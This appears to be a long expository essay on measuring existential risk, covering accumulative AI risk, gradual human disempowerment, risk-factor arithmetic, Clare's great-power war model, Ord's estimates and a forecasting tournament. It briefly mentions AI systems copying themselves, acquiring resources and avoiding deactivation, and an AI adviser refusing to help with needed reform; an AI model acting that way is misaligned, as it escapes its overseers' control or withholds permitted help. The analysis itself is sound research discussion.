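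Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that smaller disruptions from AI can add up to an existential catastrophe. Most writing on existential risk from AI describes a sudden event, and Ord says in *The Precipice* that he uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh calls this view the decisive hypothesis. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

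Her argument has four steps. AI systems cause limited harm in different places, and the harm spreads through connections between economic, political and military systems. The disruptions then reinforce each other, so each new one is harder to correct. Eventually the whole system passes a threshold where a modest shock is enough to bring it down.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

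One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to think a collapse could be global, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent. Permanence is the last and weakest step in this path, as it is for pandemics.

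Another objection is that nobody could predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity makes the model more realistic and recommends watching for early signs of instability. She accepts that researchers still need to build the dynamic models and check them against data. Until they do, it will be hard to tell a society close to collapse from one going through ordinary difficulties.

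The scenario also does poorly on distinctness because it includes cyberattacks, engineered diseases and war, which all have their own entries on other lists. Accumulation probably fits best on the map as a risk factor, since it makes society less able to survive those dangers.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow process that needs no final shock. They argue that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improves steadily and no AI system tries to seize power. The argument makes six claims:

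1. These systems serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate choices, such as voting, and partly because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
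5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one makes the others worse.
6. If all of them drift far enough, humans can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

Much depends on the claim that human work protects people's interests. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Companies serve people because people have money, which most of them earn by working. States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gives even dictators some reason to educate people and keep their support. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to do so.

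Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI companies and shared out the money, this would protect people's incomes but make them dependent on the state while the state depended less on them. Another remedy is to limit what AI may do, but companies and countries that held back would tend to lose out to competitors that didn't.

The process could look like success for a long time. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people get richer while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can pay more. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of how people use language models, adds an earlier stage in which people will probably have to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI systems working alone.

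*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) helps to define when such a loss would be existential. People would have to lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and permanently lose any realistic way to regain it. Handing more decisions to machines is not enough, because people already delegate many decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. Kulveit and colleagues say more about how people could lose influence than about why they could never regain it. The one reason they give is that AI-run surveillance and security forces could stop protests before they had any effect.

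Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but don't allow enough for people's responses that would slow the process down, such as political movements against AI. Jedlička compares people's expectations of AI to a bank run, in which customers ruin a healthy bank because they believe it will fail. Fear of advanced AI could likewise cause major conflict before the technology arrives, so a smooth slide into powerlessness seems unlikely.

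This is a reasonable objection to treating either scenario as a forecast, but a weaker objection to putting them on the map. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion against it. Jedlička shows that they may have underestimated the resistance, but does not show that it would succeed. The conflict Jedlička expects could also be a risk factor itself.

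Some critics on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, think that wise and well-aligned AI advisers would solve the problem. They argue that if people could see they were losing control, they would ask their advisers for help and change course. Other users doubt this, because an AI adviser might recognise that the government needed radical reform but refuse to help with anything that could destabilise it. The critics' argument is strongest if ordinary people have good advisers of their own and still have enough power to act on the advice.

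A reader of the LessWrong post *Gradual Disempowerment* asked when the process would count as humans losing power rather than a few humans gaining it. The answer affects where gradual disempowerment belongs on the map. If the owners of AI companies end up in charge, the outcome is closer to AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting, unchecked power. If nobody is in charge, gradual disempowerment needs its own entry. Kulveit and colleagues think both outcomes are possible.

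In *Gradual disempowerment*, 80,000 Hours notes that people disagree about how serious the problem is and that it is unclear what anyone could do about it, but still recommends that more people work on clarifying the issue. That recommendation is enough for the problem to pass the test of changing a decision, even without a remedy.

Gradual disempowerment isn't instantaneous, but it might count as irremediable under Meta's rules, since the worry is that people could never reverse it. A bigger problem is that Meta judges one model at a time. Every model might pass its tests while companies and governments together handed more and more decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring disempowerment across society instead, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

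### Short lists, long lists and unnoticed dangers

A danger left off a list that is too short may start to grow without anyone noticing. But if the list is too long, researchers divide their attention among too many dangers, and the serious ones get less than they need. OpenAI gives this as a reason for its high bar. A long list also leaves more room for the motivated reasoning that Koehler worried about.

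How serious each of the two mistakes is depends on the stage. Adding a doubtful candidate to a map takes a few sentences, whereas funding a research programme on it may take years of work and millions of dollars. It therefore makes sense to set a lower bar for mapping a candidate than for funding research on it. OpenAI's two lists are a version of this approach, and researchers could do the same with candidates whose direction or final step is still unclear.

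Even a generous list will leave out dangers nobody has imagined. Strictly requiring a causal path would have excluded nuclear winter in 1970, before anyone had worked out the mechanism. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from MIRI, a research institute that is very pessimistic about AI, argues that this problem is especially bad for advanced AI. Even if developers list every danger that the smartest people they know can think of, a system that surpasses humans in unprecedented ways could still do something none of those people could have expected.

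Meta accepts that there may be "unknown unknowns", and its framework partly addresses them. If a model introduces a new catastrophic risk that the company can't adequately estimate or limit, Meta can put the model in its highest risk category without knowing how likely the harm is, but only after someone notices the risk.

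## How is a factor's contribution to existential risk measured?

Deciding whether a factor matters enough to study or reduce requires some estimate of its size. Write X for an existential catastrophe within some period, such as the next hundred years, and f for the level of the factor. The factor's contribution is then:

Pr(X at today's f) − Pr(X at the lowest achievable f)

Suppose existential risk this century is 15% at today's level of rivalry between great powers, and would be 13% at the lowest level anyone could achieve. Rivalry then contributes two percentage points. The same subtraction works for a direct risk such as an asteroid impact.

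In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord imagined pressing a button that ruled out any great-power war for the next century, and asked how much total existential risk would fall. He guessed about a tenth, partly because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He puts total risk at about one in six, so a tenth of it is roughly 1.7 percentage points. That makes great-power war a larger contributor than most of the direct risks in *The Precipice*, according to passages quoted in the reading notes *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*.

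No real policy could remove all chance of war, as Ord's button does. If the best possible diplomacy could only halve that chance, war's contribution to existential risk would be closer to half of Ord's figure. The "lowest achievable" level also depends on who is acting and how long they have, so two researchers can agree about the danger of war and still report different contributions.

A similar subtraction gives the harm a factor could do if it got worse:

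Pr(X at the highest plausible f) − Pr(X at today's f)

In the example above, suppose an all-out arms race would raise the risk from 15% to 25%. Rivalry contributes only two percentage points now but could add another ten, so it might be more important to stop relations getting worse than to improve them. A factor that is mild today can therefore deserve attention even if its current contribution is small.

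### Preventing a war and learning that there will be none

In his book, Ord asks how much risk would disappear "if you knew that the great powers would not go to war", which is a slightly different question from the one in his interview. But learning that there will be peace would also be evidence that other things are better than expected, such as the quality of governments.

Learning that there will be no war can lower an estimate of existential risk by more than preventing war would lower the risk, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments will be competent, in which case there is no war and existential risk is 10%. Otherwise there is a war and the risk is 20%, though preventing the war without improving the governments would cut it to 16%. The overall risk is 15%. Someone who learned that there would be no war could infer that governments were competent,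 and would lower their estimate to 10%. Preventing war would lower the risk only to 13%, because there would still be a 50% chance that governments were incompetent.

War therefore contributes two points in this example, not five. A risk factor has to cause some of the danger, and the button tests whether it does. Forecasters who answer the book's version of the question may give a number too high to use in choosing what to do.

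### Why contributions need not add up to the total

Suppose misaligned AI is the only danger and poses 10 points of existential risk. Without great-power rivalry, that risk would be 6 points, because developers would be under less pressure to hurry. Rivalry therefore contributes 4 points, but these are already included in AI's 10. Adding the two contributions gives 14 points, which exceeds the total risk of 10.

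The order in which factors are removed matters too. Ending the rivalry would not lower the risk any further if misalignment were already solved, and solving misalignment would lower it by 6 points instead of 10 if the rivalry had already ended. Each contribution is correct only while everything else stays at today's level. Ord told 80,000 Hours that contributions need not sum to the whole, because removing one factor changes how much removing the next one achieves.

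Splitting the shared 4 points evenly would make the contributions sum to 10, with 8 for AI and 2 for rivalry. But these figures would be less useful for deciding what to work on, because solving misalignment would not reduce the risk by 8 points, nor would ending the rivalry reduce it by 2.

Overlap also makes published estimates harder to interpret. Ord has said that his figures for nuclear war and supervolcanic eruptions leave out their role as risk factors. If living on the brink of nuclear war makes governments more reckless with AI, the added risk belongs in his figure for AI, and a reader who looks up only nuclear war would miss it.

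### Combining independent risks

Two risks are independent if neither catastrophe makes the other more or less likely. Humanity has to survive both, so the chance of surviving is the product of the two separate chances. With independent risks of 90% and 10%, the total risk is:

1 − (0.1 × 0.9) = 91%

Suppose there are two independent existential risks, one of 90% and one of 10%, which give a total risk of 91%. Removing the first lowers the total by 81 percentage points, to 10%, while removing the second lowers it by only 1 point, to 90%. The first risk is nine times as large as the second, but removing it reduces the total by 81 times as much.

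The two savings add up to 82 points, although the total is 91. The other 9 points come from cases where both dangers would have struck (0.9 × 0.1 = 9%). Removing only one doesn't help in those cases, because the other would still destroy humanity's potential. So the contributions of independent dangers sum to less than the total, whereas those of AI and rivalry summed to more.

Progress on a large risk therefore also makes work on a small one more valuable. Once the 90% risk is gone, removing the 10% risk lowers total risk by 10 percentage points instead of 1.

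Most people find this kind of multiplication unintuitive. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) give an example in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both is then 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

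Researchers tested people's intuitions by asking them to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent disasters. Participants saw how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce that likelihood. The 783 people who completed the first experiment sensibly gave more to the risks that money reduced most, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. The pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the task to emphasise survival.

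To find the best allocation, Elga and colleagues divide the chance of surviving each risk by how much the money improves that chance. The lower the result, the more money should go to that risk. They suggest advisers show decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on overall risk, because people judge individual projects badly when the effects multiply together.

The mistake matters much less when every risk is small. In an online discussion of the study, Elga considered risks of 10% and 1%. A small reduction in the larger risk does about 10% more good than an equal reduction in the smaller one. If the larger risk is 20%, the advantage rises to about 24%. Someone who thinks every risk is below 10% can therefore add up small reductions without going far wrong. The same method would mislead someone who thinks AI will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, because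 on that view work on other risks achieves little until the danger from AI falls.

### What correlation changes

Risks may not be independent. A world that cooperates badly on AI will probably cooperate badly on pandemics too, so the two risks would tend to be high together. Ord expects some positive correlation between most pairs of risks. To check whether it matters, he first assumes that the risks are independent, then tries the two extremes of correlation.

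For risks of 90% and 10%, the results are as follows. They assume that removing one risk leaves the other unchanged.

| Relation between the risks | Total risk | Saved by removing the 90% risk | Saved by removing the 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller strikes only when the larger does | 90% | 80 points | 0 points |
| Independent | 91% | 81 points | 1 point |
| They never strike together | 100% | 90 points | 10 points |

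Positive correlation between risks lowers the total risk, because more of the danger falls in the same futures. It also makes removing only one risk less useful. If the smaller risk would cause a catastrophe only in futures where the larger one would too, removing the smaller one doesn't reduce the total.

With smaller risks, positive correlation affects the total more than negative correlation does. Independent risks of 5% and 3% give a total of 7.85%. The total rises only slightly, to 8%, if the two never occur together, but falls to 5% if the smaller risk occurs only when the larger one does.

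Miller's *When two existential risks are better than one* describes an unusual case of negative correlation between two dangers. One is unfriendly artificial general intelligence, and the other is the "great filter", something that stops nearly all life from spreading through space and so would explain why astronomers see no sign of it. In Miller's models, at most one of these can threaten humanity, so strong evidence for one is evidence against the other. People with convincing evidence for both might therefore have reason to be more optimistic than people with convincing evidence for only one.

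A correlation between two risks isn't enough to predict how removing one would affect the other, because one may cause the other or they may share a cause. The reference entry *compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change raising international tensions and so setting off a race to build AI. In that case, preventing the warming would also remove some of the danger from AI. If both risks instead resulted from poor cooperation, preventing the warming might leave the danger from AI unchanged.

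Ord is sceptical of "double catastrophes", in which two unlikely disasters have to coincide. Two independent events with a 1 in 100 chance each have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening. In one example, he supposes a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming that would multiply the existential risk from natural pandemics by ten. He puts that risk at about 1 in 10,000 a century, so the possibility of warming would add only about 1 in 22,000.

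Climate change could matter much more by moderately straining the world's ability to deal with its largest risks. If that strain has raised a risk by a tenth, to 10%, climate change contributes about 0.9 percentage points of it. Ord roughly guesses that climate change contributes between 0.1% and 1% in total as a risk factor. He told 80,000 Hours that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk put the danger from climate change much higher, largely because of such indirect effects and the possibility of civilisational collapse. He also said that hardly anyone had tried to work out the numbers, and that he would welcome a stronger case than his own.

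### The chance of an event and the chance that it is bad enough

Each probability in these calculations can be broken down further. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, divides the probability of an existential catastrophe from a particular event into two parts:

P(existential catastrophe) = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that an initial event, such as a nuclear war, happens. P2 is the probability that its severity passes the existential threshold if it happens. If nuclear war has a 20% chance of happening and a 1% chance of then passing the threshold, the existential risk from nuclear war is 0.2%.

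P1 and P2 need different kinds of evidence. To estimate P1 for nuclear war, a researcher might study past crises and false alarms. To estimate P2, the researcher would have to consider how survivors would feed themselves and whether they could restart industry. The result is a probability distribution over levels of severity, and P2 is the probability that severity exceeds the threshold.

The position of the threshold is also uncertain. Nobody knows whether civilisation could recover if 99% of people died. Two researchers might therefore agree on how many people a nuclear war would kill but disagree about P2.

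Baum sets the threshold at the collapse of civilisation, following the paper he was replying to. Under Ord's definition, a collapse counts only if humanity never recovers, so the calculation must also include the chance of recovery. Ord has said that his working assumption for risks such as nuclear war and supervolcanic eruptions was that a collapse was about ten times as likely as direct extinction, with a 90% chance of recovery. This made a permanent collapse about as likely as direct extinction, so including it roughly doubled his estimates.

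Published estimates differ in how severe an outcome they measure. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, the Beard, Rowe and Fox paper that Baum was replying to, covers some studies of extinction and others of civilisational collapse or global catastrophe. A 1% chance of global catastrophe is a very different finding from a 1% chance of extinction, so a ranking that mixes them will overstate some dangers.

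Baum's split also helps show how a risk factor raises risk. Great-power rivalry might make an engineered pandemic more likely to start (P1), because states run more weapons laboratories. It might also make the pandemic more likely to pass the threshold (P2), because states refuse to share vaccines. Suppose that without rivalry P1 is 4% and P2 is 10%, for a risk of 0.4%. If rivalry raises only P1, to 6%, the risk becomes 0.6%. If it raises only P2, to 15%, the risk is also 0.6%. If it raises both, the risk is 0.9%, an increase of 0.5 percentage points, which is more than the 0.4 points from adding the two separate increases.

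Baum acknowledges that the split works less well for catastrophes that unfold at different speeds or happen at the same time. If a pandemic struck while people were still recovering from a war, the outcome would depend on both, and a separate P2 for each would not capture their combined effect.

Baum also found that the easier a method of estimating these probabilities is to use, the worse its results tend to be. He argues that good analysis is worth the effort only when a decision depends on it. If a cheap safeguard clearly reduces a risk, officials may not need to know whether the risk is 0.1% or 1%. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but think the field could easily improve on both.

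### Clare's model of great-power war

In 2022 Stephen Clare published a model that breaks the danger from great-power conflict into steps and gives each one a probability. He did most of the work at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, and spoke to about 20 experts. The model covers the United States, China, India and Russia, which account for about half the world's military spending. Clare put the chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35%, and the chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10%.

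A war would have to be far worse than any in history to end humanity. The Second World War killed about 75 million people, or 3% of the world's population, so an extinction-level war would need to be about 30 times as severe. Clare therefore wanted to know exactly how a war could do so much damage, and he distinguished three kinds of pathway:

- Tension between great powers makes other dangers worse, whether or not a war follows.
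- A war causes an existential catastrophe directly, through nuclear weapons or weapons that nobody has invented yet.
- Humanity survives the war, but the winner imposes its values on the world forever, or a second disaster strikes before people have recovered.

The future weapons matter most in the model. Clare estimated the chance of a catastrophe from them separately for a century with a great-power war and a century without one:

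| Step | Without a great-power war | With a great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| Someone develops transformative military technology | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Someone deploys it | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Deployment causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

A government might deploy a weapon that could kill its own side. Clare points out that weapons can behave differently on a battlefield than in tests, and that a government losing a war might accept a risk it would normally refuse. Accidents can also happen in peacetime, so the first column isn't zero.

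An example with values from these ranges shows how the calculation works. Suppose the chance of development is 60%, and a war raises the chance of deployment from 15% to 50% and the chance of catastrophe after deployment from 5% to 8%.

Without a war: 0.60 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.45%

With a war: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.08 = 2.4%

With a 35% chance of war, the average risk is about 1.1%. If war were impossible, the risk would still be 0.45%. War therefore contributes about 0.7 percentage points, and the new weapons would pose the rest of the risk even without war.

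This difference affects how to read Clare's main result, a total of 1% to 2% by 2100. He describes it both as the chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war and as the sum of all the risks in his model. These are the same only if the sum excludes accidents that would have happened in peacetime. If it includes them, war contributes less than the total.

The other modelled pathways add very little. For nuclear war, Clare started from researcher Luisa Rodriguez's estimate that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would have about an 11% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter. He lowered this to about 5% because scientists dispute the underlying research. Even a severe nuclear winter would probably leave survivors who could rebuild.

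He assumed a 1% chance that a war would lead to a global totalitarian takeover and a 1% chance that the takeover would last forever, so the chance of permanent rule by the winner is 1 in 10,000 if a war happens. He put the risk from a second disaster at about the same level, since a war would have to leave humanity extremely weak without killing everyone, and the next disaster would have to come soon afterwards.

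Over 99% of the modelled risk therefore passes through future technology, the part of the model with the least evidence. For a century with a war, multiplying the lowest values gives a risk of 0.075% if the technology has a 50% chance of being developed. Multiplying the highest values, and assuming the technology is certain to be developed, gives 17.5%, more than 200 times as much. Clare expected some of his inputs to change by a factor of ten as research continued, but he thought the gaps between pathways were wide enough for his main conclusions to hold.

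History gives some reason to worry about new weapons. The historian Ian Morris has guessed that Western countries' capacity to make war grew fiftyfold between 1900 and 2000, mostly because of new inventions. People today may be as unable to foresee the next weapons as people in the early 1930s were to foresee nuclear ones. But if the twentieth century was an exception, future weapons may not be so much worse than existing ones.

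Clare's result also has the problem of overlap. Dangerous military technology would probably include AI and engineered diseases, which are already listed as direct risks. Adding his 1% to 2% to separate estimates for AI and pandemics would count much of the same danger twice.

### Tension short of war

Clare listed tension between great powers as a pathway but left it out of his calculation because he was too unsure how it worked. This is a serious omission, because the United States and the Soviet Union built most of their nuclear weapons during the Cold War without fighting each other directly. Tension can also block agreements. Clare mentions reports that the United States and Russia held up a strong treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

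He wasn't certain that tension between countries raises existential risk overall. Rival countries may adopt different policies, so that one mistake doesn't harm everyone. COVID-19 might have been worse if every country had had the same poor response. Governments that fear an attack may also invest more in defences, some of which would help against accidents. But the Cold War suggests that rivals also build a great many offensive weapons.

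Clare noted that his total was close to Ord's estimate of 1.7 points, but the agreement is weaker support than it seems because the two estimates measure partly different things. Ord expected less risk without great-power war because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons, which are largely effects of lower tension. Clare didn't model those effects, and counted mainly what new weapons might do once they were built. A full estimate could be higher or lower than either.

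Several of the academics Clare consulted strongly disliked the model. They objected that it left out feedback, such as a new weapon increasing the tension that led countries to build it. Such loops are hard to include in a chain of probabilities, because each step affects only the steps after it. The academics also pointed out that the model omitted important actors. A smaller state might develop weapons of mass destruction itself, or a regional conflict might draw in the great powers, as happened in the Balkans before the First World War.

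Clare accepted the first objection. He had left out the other actors mainly for practical reasons, though he also thought most of the risk came from direct dealings between the great powers. His own results give some reason to doubt this, because if nearly all the danger comes from future technology, the countries that matter are the ones most likely to develop it. One reader suggested that these might include Britain, France and Israel, which Clare had not counted as great powers.

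*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* extends the complaint about feedback to the whole field. It argues that effective altruists neglect how dangers arise from a complex, interconnected world, and that simple models of separate risks are incomplete. However, it doesn't reject simple models. A critic who wants to replace Clare's numbers still has to say how large the missing effects are, and with an explicit model, they can at least see which inputs to dispute.

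### What has changed since 2022

The contribution formula starts from today's level of a factor, so an estimate can go out of date even if the reasoning behind it was sound. About five years after finishing the text of *The Precipice*, Ord reviewed how the risks from climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI had changed. Estimates for war and rivalry need a similar review. If relations between great powers have worsened since 2022, some of the harm that was only possible then should count towards the current contribution of war and rivalry.

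Clare puts the direct danger from great-power war at 1% to 2%, while 80,000 Hours gives a wider range of 0.05% to 2%. At 0.05%, war would still pose a greater direct danger than asteroids by Ord's estimates, but it would no longer be comparable to the largest risks.

The work of Elga and colleagues affects how readers should use such figures, because the value of removing one risk depends on the size of the others. Removing a 1.5% risk from war would lower total risk by close to 1.5 percentage points if the other risks are small, but by only 0.15 points if there is an independent 90% risk from AI. However, rivalry may be one of the reasons the risk from AI is so high, in which case reducing rivalry could be worth much more. A reader with a high estimate for AI therefore needs to know about the effect of tension on the AI race, which Clare left out.

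Clare's inputs on AI are also the most likely to be out of date. In 2022 he thought military AI did not yet amount to an arms race. He cited an estimate that the US defence department had spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, roughly 0.7% of its budget. He expected that to change if AI became more useful or international tension rose. Nearly all of the risk in his model depends on new technology, so anyone revising his risk estimate would have to start with how quickly armed forces are now adopting AI and how much rivalry is speeding them up.

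## What do probability estimates say about misaligned AI and the other risks?

The best-known figures that compare misaligned AI with other dangers come from a table in Ord's *The Precipice*. They are his best guesses, as of 2020, at the chance that each source will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years:

| Source | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
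| Human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruptions | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
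| All sources | 1 in 6 |

The figure for AI is more than half of the total, but the estimates with the best evidence are those for the smallest risks. Astronomers think they have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across, and about 95% of those between one and ten kilometres. Humanity's long survival is also evidence that the total risk from natural dangers is low. If natural dangers had carried a 1% risk of extinction each century, the chance of lasting 2,000 centuries would have been about two in a billion (0.99^2000).

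No comparable record exists for AI. Ord told 80,000 Hours that his 10% estimate combines about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future.

His figure for engineered pandemics is over 300 times his figure for natural ones. Someone who designs a disease as a weapon may be trying to kill as many people as possible. Natural diseases evolve to spread, and killing the host often doesn't help with that.

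### What Ord's figures assume

Ord's 1 in 6 estimate allows for the efforts he expects people to make. He expects near misses and visible progress in AI and biotechnology to make people take the risks from both more seriously. If humanity mostly kept ignoring existential risks, he would put the total at about 1 in 3. Many other estimates assume that work on a risk will continue at about its current level, so his 1 in 3 is the fairer comparison with them.

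Ord wrote that each figure could easily be a factor of 3 too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird thought this suggested too much precision, because for some risks even the number of zeros is uncertain. One reader pointed out that rounding a number to the nearest power of ten changes it by a factor of at most √10, or about 3.2. That may be where Ord's "factor of 3" comes from, but it covers only the rounding error, and the estimate being rounded could be wrong by much more.

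Aird also couldn't tell what Ord's AI figure covers. It clearly includes AI systems that seize control to pursue their own goals, but it may not include people who use obedient AI to take power, or AI that makes nuclear deterrence less stable. If Ord left these out, his estimate for AI as a whole would be higher than 1 in 10.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reassessed four of the risks. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen because emissions were heading for the lower part of the range scientists had considered, and because extreme warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide now seemed less likely.

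He thought nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also pulled out.

Ord saw large changes in both directions for pandemics and AI. Scientists had developed COVID-19 vaccines within a year, but governments then spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. The largest technology companies were racing each other to build AI, while governments had begun to take its dangers seriously. Ord was somewhat reassured that the leading systems were now language models, which don't have to act as agents. That point is now out of date, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes AI systems that increasingly operate on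 their own.

Ord gave no new numbers in the talk. He said the old ones were heavily rounded and none had "moved that far".

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Lancet commissioners took their extinction forecasts from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament collected estimates from 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general.

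*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone could argue and revise their forecasts again.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so it is hard to reward accuracy. For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes for top forecasters. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and earned more for getting close. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it rewards knowing a group's opinions even if the group is wrong. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments.

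The organisers asked about catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, meaning fewer than 5,000 people left. The superforecasters' median answers appear below beside Ord's figures, which cover a slightly longer period and include permanent collapse and dystopia as well as extinction.

| Source | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
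|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Natural causes such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9% | 1% | 17% |

The pathogen figures come from a survey after the tournament, without debate, because the institute's funders worried that discussing pathogens might spread dangerous ideas.

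The experts were more worried. AI specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 12% and of extinction from AI at 3%. The median expert estimated a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from all causes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but they ranked AI first for extinction, at about five times the probability of nuclear war. Baum's distinction between the chance of an event and the chance that it is bad enough helps to explain this, because superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe would be much harder to survive. Dividing the superforecasters' extinction estimate for each risk by their catastrophe estimate suggests that about 18% of AI catastrophes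 would end in extinction, compared with 2% of nuclear ones and 1% of those from engineered pathogens. Ratios of medians are only a rough guide, but the difference is large.

Their median extinction estimates for individual risks add up to about 0.5%, half of the 1% they gave for all causes. Medians for separate risks don't have to add up to the overall median, and the participants may also have allowed for dangers that the organisers hadn't listed.

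### Why debate changed so few minds

After four months of discussion, and despite the prizes, neither side had changed the other's views much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) says this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically. It argues that the result makes more sense if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, with little risk that events would prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

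People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pathogens and nuclear war. Part of the disagreement over AI risk may therefore come from different views of how fragile the world is, and have little to do with AI itself.

The format may have contributed. Participants who commented on the results described hastily written notes, anonymous teammates and waits of more than a week for a reply. One wished there had been calls to discuss the disagreements in depth.

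The Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation in a second project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 22 people with opposing views, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The concerned group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics at 0.1%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, thought that by the end the two groups largely understood each other's arguments, but their estimates had hardly converged. He discussed the project with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

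The organisers also looked for events before 2030 that might settle the argument. The best candidate was a conclusion by independent evaluators that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Learning whether this had happened would close only about one point of the 25-point gap, on average, though it would close more if the evaluators did reach that conclusion. The sceptics said they would then raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a conclusion by 2030. A war between major powers would also change the concerned group's estimates a lot, perhaps because it would speed up investment in AI.

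Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Their risk estimates were also much closer for the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction or a collapse in population and wellbeing in that time, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon the danger would come. Timing affects what to work on first, but even a 30% long-run risk is a reason to work on the problem at some point.

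### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

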